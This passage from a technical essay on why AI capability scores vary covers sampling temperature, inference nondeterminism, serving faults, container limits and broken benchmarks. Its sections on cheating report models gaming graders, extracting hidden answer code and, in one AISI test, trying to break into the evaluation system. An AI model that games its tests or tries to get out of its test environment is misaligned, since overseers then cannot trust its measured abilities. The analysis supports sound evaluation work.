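where zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. The software picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are in contention, with 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at 0.2 they become 88% and 12%. At zero the formula no longer works, and the software simply takes the token with the highest logit, a method known as greedy decoding.

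Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model follow its most likely path more often. On a task that it solves 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it may succeed almost always at 0.2 if that path leads to the right answer, and almost never if it doesn't. This is why the relative sizes of the two kinds of variance reversed between temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2 in Wang's CRUXEval results. With one run per task, a single model's total variance is always s(1 − s), where s is its average score, so the total can change only if s does. Wang found that the total for pairs of models was similarly stable, except when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Most frontier models now do that, so a reviewer would need to check whether the pattern holds for them.

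### Why a temperature of zero is not enough

On most servers, the same prompt can produce different answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in many orders and got 102 different totals. Rounding errors are larger in the formats that servers commonly use. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025)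 compares BF16, a common 16-bit format that stores 7 binary digits of each number's fraction, with the 32-bit format FP32, which stores 23.

The order of addition depends on how many requests the server handles together. Servers group requests into batches because this is faster, and the graphics chip divides the work among its many cores. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, give them to different cores and add up the partial results. This groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding.

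A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers. But the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which is random from the customer's side. Engineers often blame the unpredictable order in which the cores finish instead, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that this plays no part when a model generates text with standard software. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result every time.

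A change in the last digits usually has no effect because one token is well ahead of the others, but it can reverse the order of two tokens that are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" was ahead of "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one occasion, and "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports the same pattern across several models and chips, with numerical differences barely moving probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affecting those between 0.2 and 0.8. Once two runs produce different tokens, everything after that point can differ, because each run continues from its own text.

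Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this with Qwen3-235B, one of the models in the provider tests. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words that introduce Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

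The researchers then replaced the server's kernels, the small programs that carry out mathematical operations on the chip, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. Batch-invariant kernels are slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

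Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices, does not eliminate run-to-run variance. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the sampling of tokens but not the numerical differences between batches. Avoiding other users' traffic is not always enough either. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that answers could still change when requests were sent one at a time to a server with no other load. This happened when the server reused stored computations for the beginning of a prompt, which altered how many tokens it processed in one pass.

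### How much the score moves

Answers can differ in wording and still get the same score, and all 80 accounts of Feynman's life may have been equally accurate. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by running four small open-weight models with greedy decoding on 12 server configurations, which combined two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. With BF16, over 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH500 differed somewhere between configurations, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 percentage point.

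On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the standard deviation for the same model was 9.15 points. That is about what 30 coin tosses would give (9.1 points), so temperature zero removed very little of the noise expected from random sampling. In FP32, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME and 0.12 points on MATH500, but FP32 doubles the memory and time the model needs. The models in this experiment had at most 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

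Agents can accumulate more of these differences because they work through many steps. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated their SWE-bench Verified experiments at temperature zero, the standard deviation of the score was no smaller than at the usual temperature for any combination of model and scaffold. For one model it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, though ten passes per combination are too few to establish an increase. Greedy decoding only delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token moved from the 5th to the 56th, which is still very early in a long run.

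The differences were large enough to change whether a task succeeded. For Devstral-2 in one scaffold at temperature zero, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts was 24.9 percentage points higher than the single-attempt success rate. A developer who reports one greedy run as the model's definite result could therefore understate what the model achieves when an attacker tries again.

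Some models' scores vary much less between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort on 50 computer-use tasks. The model fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none. Counting a task as solved if any of the five runs solved it raised the success rate only from 87.2% to 88.0%. These counts imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.3 points for a single pass through the tasks, while Wang's approximation predicts 3.3. A reviewer who relied on the approximation here could dismiss a real gap as noise, so measuring the run-to-run variance with a few repeats is better where the budget allows.

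### Random variation and serving faults

Averaging over more runs removes most of the random variation. Yuan and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and compared average scores across six server configurations. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME in BF16, the averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64. The researchers attribute most of this spread to numerical precision. That seems doubtful, because the standard deviations were still 1.2 and 0.7 points in FP32. Wang's approximation predicts 1.6 and 0.8 points from ordinary sampling alone for a model that solves about half the problems.

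Numerical differences are harder to average away at temperature zero. If one provider always uses the same chips and similar batch sizes, a near-tie between two tokens may produce the same token in every run there and the other token at another provider. Repeating the test at both providers would then reproduce the difference. At a normal temperature, the software samples each token at random, and rounding changes the probabilities only slightly. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend several runs with random sampling, or FP32 if a tester wants to rely on a single greedy run.

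Serving faults shift the average itself. Suppose the model's true score on GPQA Diamond is 77%, but one provider fails to answer 5% of requests and the tester marks these wrong. The expected score drops to 0.95 × 77%, or 73.2%, a loss of 3.9 points. The next table compares this loss with the gap that chance could produce between two providers without faults, using Wang's approximation:

| Runs per question at each provider | 95% limit for a gap due to chance | Expected gap due to the fault |
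|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 4 | 2.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 16 | 1.5 points | 3.9 points |
| 32 | 1.0 points | 3.9 points |

The fault's effect can't be distinguished from noise in a single run, but with 16 or 32 runs it produces a highly significant gap, which a reviewer could easily mistake for evidence of weak elicitation.

Differences between providers have persisted in tests with many more runs than Epoch AI used. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and their providers, tests gpt-oss-120b with 16 runs per provider on GPQA Diamond and 32 on AIME 2025. Willison (2025) called the differences surprising in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* and found the largest on AIME. An average of 32 runs on 30 problems has a run-to-run standard error of at most 1.6 points, so chance would rarely separate two providers by more than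 4.5 points. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

A reviewer needs the individual responses as well as the scores to find a serving fault. Rate-limit errors and timeouts leave error messages, and a hidden token limit makes many answers stop at about the same length. If the reasoning-effort setting is lost, token counts should be similar at every level. Most of these faults lower the score, so the side with the lower score should check its responses first. A lost effort setting can raise or lower the score, since a model tested at "low" may have run at a higher level.

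Some provider-side changes leave no trace in the responses. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested six pairings of coding agent and hosted model, running each pairing 52 times on the task of improving the same machine-learning program. They fixed the agent versions and model names but could not control the builds, load and routing behind each endpoint, which may change at any time. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the spread between the six pairings' averages. The spread between identical runs includes the effects of any serving changes during the two days of testing.

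Such changes are more likely when a developer and a reviewer test weeks apart, and a change between their tests would look like a real gap no matter how many runs each side made. The reviewer can reduce this risk by alternating between the two set-ups over the same period, so that a change at the provider affects both scores.

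## Which runs count: machine failures and cheating

An agent needs a working computer as well as a working API. In most agentic tests, the model writes and runs programs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine's memory and processor time. If the container uses too much memory, the software that manages it shuts it down and the run ends. The tester then has to decide how to score the unfinished run.

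Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a score gap that arose in this way. Anthropic runs Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for models, on its own cluster. Its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of machine errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount and killed it as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it temporarily.

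Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, in the same scaffold and on the same tasks, under six different limits, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount (1x) to no limit at all. The main results were:

| Limit on memory and processing | Runs lost to machine errors | Change in score from 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | about +2 points (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

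### When more memory means more ability

Up to 3x, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. This barely affected the score, because most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. In those runs, the model was exploring when it hit the resource limit and had not been heading towards a correct solution.

Going from a 3x limit to no limit prevented machine errors in another 1.6% of runs, but the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if all of those runs had succeeded, they would explain less than half of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites. In one task, fitting a Bayesian network (a kind of statistical model), some models begin by installing the standard Python data-science packages. With a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before the model writes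 any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, so they don't need the packages.

A crash caused by a brief spike in memory use is a machine fault. A memory limit that rules out a workable approach is part of elicitation, like a token budget, because the tester chose how much to give the model. When the two parties decide what to do about a gap, they should repair a fault whatever the safety claim is, but the right limit depends on the attacker. Anthropic recommends a limit high enough to prevent most spurious crashes but low enough to keep the score within noise of its value at the guaranteed amount of memory. For Terminal-Bench, that limit is about 3x the guaranteed amount. This is sensible for a leaderboard but less suitable for a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, since almost any attacker can rent a machine with more memory.

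The statistical evidence for a change at 3x is weaker than the explanation suggests. Anthropic gives no standard errors, but a difference of about 2 points with a p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of roughly 2.3 points. The 95% interval for the effect of moving from 1x to 3x would then run from about −2.5 to +6.5 points, so there could be a substantial change even though none was detected. With the same standard error, the rise of almost 4 points beyond 3x would have a p-value of about 0.08 on its own. The best evidence for the two patterns is that particular tasks that need a lot of memory improved when the limit rose.

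The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose programming tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. Assuming 2,270 runs per setting, chance alone would keep the gap within about 1.6 points 95% of the time for a model that solves 80% of the problems, or 2.1 points for one that solves half, according to Wang's approximation. The difference is therefore borderline, although Anthropic reports that scores rose steadily with each increase in memory.

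Anthropic advises being sceptical of differences of less than 3 points between agentic coding scores unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. It has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because traffic slows the API, but hasn't measured this properly. A developer can avoid the problem by reserving hardware for its tests, which an outside reviewer can't easily do. When time limits are tight, a slow API could make the reviewer's score lower than the developer's even if the reviewer is just as skilled.

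### Successes that the model did not earn

Machine faults usually turn possible successes into failures. Cheating has the opposite effect, and the way testers score it can change a result greatly. The clearest example is the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models.

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its software tasks, usually by paying people to do them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

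probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. A time horizon of two hours therefore means that the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself may finish much faster.

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

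| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Few elicitation effects are that large. AISI's twentyfold increase in the token budget lengthened one model's 80% time horizon about sixfold. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold and under an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, a factor of about three. If a developer and a reviewer scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating differently, their results could therefore differ by far more than if one of them had used a bad scaffold.

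Time horizons make such disagreements look larger than success rates do. If the curve for GPT-5.6 Sol were as steep as the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, moving the horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours would raise the success rate on an 11.3-hour task from 50% to about 93%, which is still a large difference. The estimates are also least stable at the top of the range, where METR has few tasks and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Once a model succeeds at nearly everything in the suite, the point where the curve crosses 50% lies beyond most of the data, and a few runs can shift it substantially.

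METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, so a model gets no credit for work it didn't do. But a model that copied the answer to a ten-hour task might have been able to do the work honestly, so the lowest figure may understate its ability. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks, which were the most informative ones for a model at this level. The choice also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas the other two figures would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

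A small amount of cheating can matter too. METR used an AI monitor to check 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers judged 14 of them to be real cheating. Those 14 were under 4% of the runs, but counting them as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

### How common cheating is

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, searched its past test records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results for CAISI, distinguish solution contamination, in which a model finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the model found the answer online. On SWE-bench Verified,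 0.1% of runs succeeded by looking up later versions of the code and 0.2% by gaming the tests. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which requires the model to exploit a specific software vulnerability, at least 4.8% of runs passed by crashing the server without exploiting it.

Those rates are averages over several models, so cheating could still explain a gap in one model's score even though most of the rates look too low. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and all five successes from gaming the tests came from o4-mini, which raised its score by one percentage point. On CVE-Bench, cheating was concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks, whose loopholes several models found. If a model finds a loophole in one of the 15 tasks on every run, its score rises by 6.7 points, however many runs the tester makes.

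All of these rates are lower bounds because the AI reviewers may have missed some cases. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several AI reviewers read each record and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI kept only cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people then checked the apparent successes.

Models attempt to cheat much more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined attempted to cheat on its hacking tasks. The news site The Decoder, citing AISI's chart, gives rates of 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI says that staff read transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and that it knows of no successful cheating in those results. Asking the models is not a good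 substitute for this review, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

A machine fault can also lead a model to cheat. In one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model tried unsuccessfully to break into AISI's evaluation system by running code on an outside service. If the attempt had worked, the faulty task would have produced a false success instead of a false failure.

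A reviewer and a developer may see different amounts of cheating because they worded the instructions differently. METR believes that both the scaffold's prompts and the task instructions influence how often models cheat. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its Cybench prompt never told models not to look up answers online. Its CVE-Bench prompt was too strict. It banned looking up any additional information, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code to study it. A model that obeyed this rule would have been under-elicited and would have looked less capable than one that ignored it. CAISI also discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers had not, but only by reading transcripts those testers had published.

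### Tasks that reject correct solutions

Sometimes a run finishes without crashing and the model works honestly, but the scoring is wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that testers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July after an audit, which it reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

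SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, taken from the histories of real software projects. The model must add a feature, and hidden tests check the result. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and examining failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and according to their judgements, 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

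Most of the faults make scores too low. Some hidden tests require details missing from the instructions, such as a particular implementation, and some instructions omit requirements or mislead the model. But other tests check too little and let incomplete work pass. The agent-led review found this last fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers considered it the main problem in 9.4%.

Models can sometimes pass broken tasks. By the agent-led count, about 23% of the tasks had faults other than weak tests. If no model could pass those, scores could not exceed about 77%, yet the best model has reached 80.3%. Models must sometimes meet the unstated requirements by luck, by imitating the surrounding code or by seeing the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some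 models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The benchmark therefore produced both false failures and false successes.

Broken tasks can create a gap between a developer's score and a reviewer's if only one of them removes the tasks. If both keep them, the faults affect both scores and mostly cancel out. METR removed seven faulty tasks from its measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The older GPT-5 gained by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. But a reviewer who removed the tasks would have reported a longer time horizon than a developer who kept them, even with the same elicitation.

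METR called its own procedure highly biased because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. Checking only failures can reveal tests that reject good work but not tests that accept bad work, so every correction raises the score. OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified has the same limitation. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit could reveal little about false successes among the problems that models usually passed.

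### Count as failure, drop or repeat

Once testers have identified faulty runs, they can count them as failures, drop them or repeat them. The bias depends on which runs the fault affects. Suppose a test has 50 short tasks, which a model solves 80% of the time, and 50 long ones, which it solves 20% of the time. With one run per task on a reliable machine, its expected score is 50%. Now suppose that 10 of the 50 long runs crash, and that repeated runs crash at the same rate until one finishes:

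| Which long runs crash | Count as failures | Drop | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 48% | 53% | 50% |
| Only runs that would have failed | 50% | 56% | 52.5% |
| Only runs that would have succeeded | 40% | 44% | 40% |

Counting crashes as failures can make a score too low but never too high. The score is accurate if the crashed runs would have failed anyway, as was true of most of Anthropic's crashes at 1x. When a developer claims that a model can't do something, however, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

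Dropping crashed runs gives more weight to tasks that rarely crash, which are often short and easy. Testers can avoid this by averaging the scores within each task before averaging across tasks, as long as every task has at least one valid run. METR could not do this for GPT-5.6 Sol because some long tasks had no valid runs left.

Repeating a crashed run is best when the crash is unrelated to what the model was doing. Otherwise, it gives some runs extra chances. AISI's *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for the widely used testing software Inspect, warns of this and advises testers to check whether the results of repeated runs differ significantly from the rest. Inspect offers settings for all three policies, so two parties using it can still treat crashes differently. By default, it scores a refusal on whatever the model produced, but a tester can choose to treat refusals as errors.

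None of the policies recovers the true score when the crashes affect only runs that would have succeeded. This can happen when the only approach that works needs more memory than the container has. The tester then has to raise the memory limit and repeat all runs of the affected tasks, including those that finished.

Cheating calls for a similar remedy, which is to close the loophole and repeat every run of that task. Models may cheat most on tasks they can't solve honestly, and dropping the cheating runs would then remove hard tasks and make the score too high. Repeating only those runs until the model doesn't cheat doesn't solve the problem either, because it keeps only honest attempts and gives the model extra chances. CAISI suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. That is practical for a single tester, but a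 developer who sees little cheating and a reviewer who sees a lot could use different policies on the same test.

The two parties can at least measure how much the policy matters by scoring all the doubtful runs first as failures and then as successes. For Anthropic's 1x setting, the two results would differ by 5.8 points. METR made an even more generous calculation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success and removing the seven faulty tasks. The time horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR still considered this far from concerning, so its conclusion did not depend on the policy.

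The range for GPT-5.6 Sol was too wide for that. METR concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also states that the model does not reach the lower High threshold. METR's time horizon could provide little independent support for that claim.

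## Hacking challenges: 29% and then 95%

In a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise from computer-security contests, the player has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such tasks at high-school level, taken from a practice site. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its model Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 of these tasks, usually quoted as 29%. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that they had solved 81 of 85, or 95%, using OpenAI models. They concluded that earlier studies had not shown the full extent of what models could do.

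The gap of 66 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly ±11 points, so chance can't explain it. But the model, the scaffold and the list of tasks all changed between the two results, and the second result allowed five attempts per task. We would need to separate the effects of these changes to know how much of the rise came from better elicitation.

### One attempt or several

A task's pass@1 is the probability p that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

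*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows that substituting the observed success rate for the unknown p gives a biased estimate, too low on average. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so a sample with too few successes lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky sample raises it.

Their alternative uses only counting. Suppose the tester makes n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and c of them succeed. Now pick k of the n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Since n − c attempts failed, C(n − c, k) of these selections contain only failures. The share of selections with at least one success is therefore

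estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Any k of the n attempts are as good a sample as k fresh ones, so each selection contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging over all selections leaves that expected value unchanged.

With ten attempts, two successes and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78, while the biased formula gives 0.67. A different outcome in a single run would change the estimate considerably, to 0.50 with one success or 0.92 with three. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per task to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

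### Why an average pass@1 cannot be converted

To calculate pass@k, a tester needs the results for each task. Chen and colleagues give three programming problems that their model Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average pass@1 is 36%. Ten attempts would almost certainly solve the first problem, and would solve the second 84% of the time and the third 5% of the time, so the average pass@10 is 63%. If all three problems had a success probability of 36%, pass@10 would be 99%.

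For a given average pass@1, pass@k is highest when every task is equally hard. It is lowest when the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, because extra attempts then solve no new tasks.

The hacking results are much closer to the lower limit. With InterCode's original agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. If every task had the same 26-in-85 chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved 1 − (59/85)¹⁰, or 97%, of them, which is about 83 tasks. Wang's approximation, which assumes an uneven spread of difficulty, still predicts about 53. The older GPT-4 solved 40 tasks in one attempt and 53 in ten, whereas equal difficulty predicts all 85.

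A developer who reported 31% for GPT-4o and a reviewer who reported 51% could therefore both be right about the same model in the same agent. Putting 31% into the formula would wrongly suggest that the reviewer's score was far too low, so neither of them could use it to check whether the two scores agree.

### Where the extra tasks came from

InterCode's original agent lets the model issue ten commands per task and shows it only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each output. Turtayev and colleagues showed the model the full history and longer outputs, installed more software, and made it reply in a fixed format that the scaffold could read reliably. They also used ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes down a thought before each command. Later they raised the limit to 30 turns and had o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, write a plan partway through, while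 GPT-4o still chose the commands.

| Set-up | Attempts per task | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1 | 26 |
| New prompting and tools | 1 | 71 |
| Planning by o1-preview and more turns added | 1 | 76 |
| Same as the previous row | 5 | 81 |

New prompting and tools account for 45 of the 55 extra tasks. GPT-4o had one attempt at each of the same tasks before and after this change, so the gain is strong evidence that the original agent under-elicited the model. A sign test gives a p-value below one in a million even for the least favourable pattern of gains and losses that fits the two totals. However, Turtayev and colleagues refined the agent on the same 85 tasks they scored it on, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

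The evidence for the planning step is weaker. It added five solved tasks, and even five gains with no losses would give a p-value of 0.06. It also brought in a second model, so the gain may partly reflect that model's ability rather than GPT-4o's.

Giving the improved agent five attempts instead of one raised the number of tasks solved by another five, whereas giving the original agent ten attempts had raised it by 17. The gain was smaller because the improved agent solved many tasks on its first attempt that the original agent had needed several attempts to solve, or never solved. How much of the total rise is attributed to repeated attempts therefore depends on whether the tester adds attempts before or after improving the agent.

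### Changing one part at a time

Turtayev and colleagues then ran an ablation study, changing one part of the final set-up at a time to see which parts mattered. The totals don't show which tasks each change gained or lost, but they limit the possible p-values. A drop from 81 tasks to 78 means at least three losses. Three losses with no gains would give a p-value of 0.25, and any gains would make it higher. The full set-up had failed only four tasks, so no change could gain more than four.

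| Change to the final set-up | Tasks solved | Sign-test p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 79 | at least 0.50 |
| No planning | 78 | at least 0.25 |
| No extra software | 78 | at least 0.25 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds, not 5 minutes | 78 | at least 0.25 |
| 10 turns, not 30 | 77 | at least 0.12 |
| Original command format | 73 | 0.008 to 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o | 71 | 0.002 to 0.03 |

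Only the switch to a smaller model has a clear effect whatever the pattern of gains and losses. The original command format probably matters too. The other five differences could be due to chance, so the study can't show that planning or the extra software helped.

It can't show that they were useless either. With five attempts per task, even a large change in each attempt's chance of success may barely affect the total. If that chance falls from 80% to 50% on some task, pass@5 falls only from 99.97% to 97%. Repeating a single-attempt comparison several times would have been more informative.

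### Project Naptime

Six months earlier, Google's Project Zero security team had published a cleaner demonstration of under-elicitation. Glazunov and Brand (2024) re-ran two parts of Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), a suite of security tests. In Meta's version, the model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would make the program misbehave. The model could not write out any reasoning or test its answer first.

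Glazunov and Brand's framework, Naptime, let the model reason at length, use programming tools, and take up to 16 steps. The best score rose from 5% to 100% on the "Buffer Overflow" tests and from 24% to 76% on the "Advanced Memory Corruption" tests. These scores include partial credit.

They also ran Meta's original prompt again with different numbers of attempts, which separates the effect of more attempts from that of a better set-up. The results for GPT-4 Turbo were:

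| Test | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer Overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Advanced Memory Corruption, corrected | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

On the first test, one attempt with Naptime scored far higher than twenty attempts with the original prompt. All the successes with the original prompt earned only partial credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at about 50% however many attempts they made. A model can therefore still be badly under-elicited when more attempts no longer raise its score.

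The second test shows a smaller effect once its faults are removed. Many tasks had an unintended easy solution, and without it GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime fell from 76% to 55%. Glazunov and Brand also made crash detection more reliable. Before they removed the easy solution, this change alone doubled the model's single-attempt score with the original prompt, from 16% to 32%. Faulty tasks and better grading therefore explain a good part of the rise from 24% to 76%, while elicitation explains much more of the rise on the first test.

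Both comparisons use the same model and the same tasks. Meta also generated the test programs artificially, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. Naptime is therefore better evidence of under-elicitation than the rise from 29% to 95%.

The gain varied widely between models. With 20 attempts on the Buffer Overflow tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 2% to 99%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 19% to 21%. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 26% with Naptime, and up to 72% when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

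### How much more could Gemini 1.0 have done?

Turtayev and colleagues did not test Gemini 1.0. It would not necessarily have matched GPT-4o's rise above 80% with better prompting and tools, even though GPT-4o's score with the original agent, 31%, was almost the same as Gemini 1.0's. Gains in the Naptime results varied by model, and Gemini 1.0 might have gained as much as Gemini 1.5 Pro did there, or as little as GPT-3.5 Turbo. To find out, a tester would have to run Gemini 1.0 in both agents, on the same tasks and with the same number of attempts.

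The task lists also differed, although this matters much less. Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15 of the 100 tasks. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two needed a model that could see images, and one had an outdated flag. They report that DeepMind excluded the same 15 and seven more, which would leave 78 tasks, but DeepMind's result covers 81. Regardless of this mismatch, even if Gemini 1.0 had solved seven more tasks, it would have reached only 31 of 85, or 36%.

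The exclusions matter more when Turtayev and colleagues compare their results with those of EnIGMA, a more elaborate agent from earlier in 2024 that had solved 72 of all 100 tasks. If the 15 excluded tasks were also impossible for EnIGMA, its score becomes 72 of 85, or 85%. EnIGMA's score also did not use repeated attempts, according to *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). With one attempt, Turtayev and colleagues' best agent solved 76 tasks. On equal terms, the lead of 95% to 72% may therefore have been only four tasks.

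### Remembered answers

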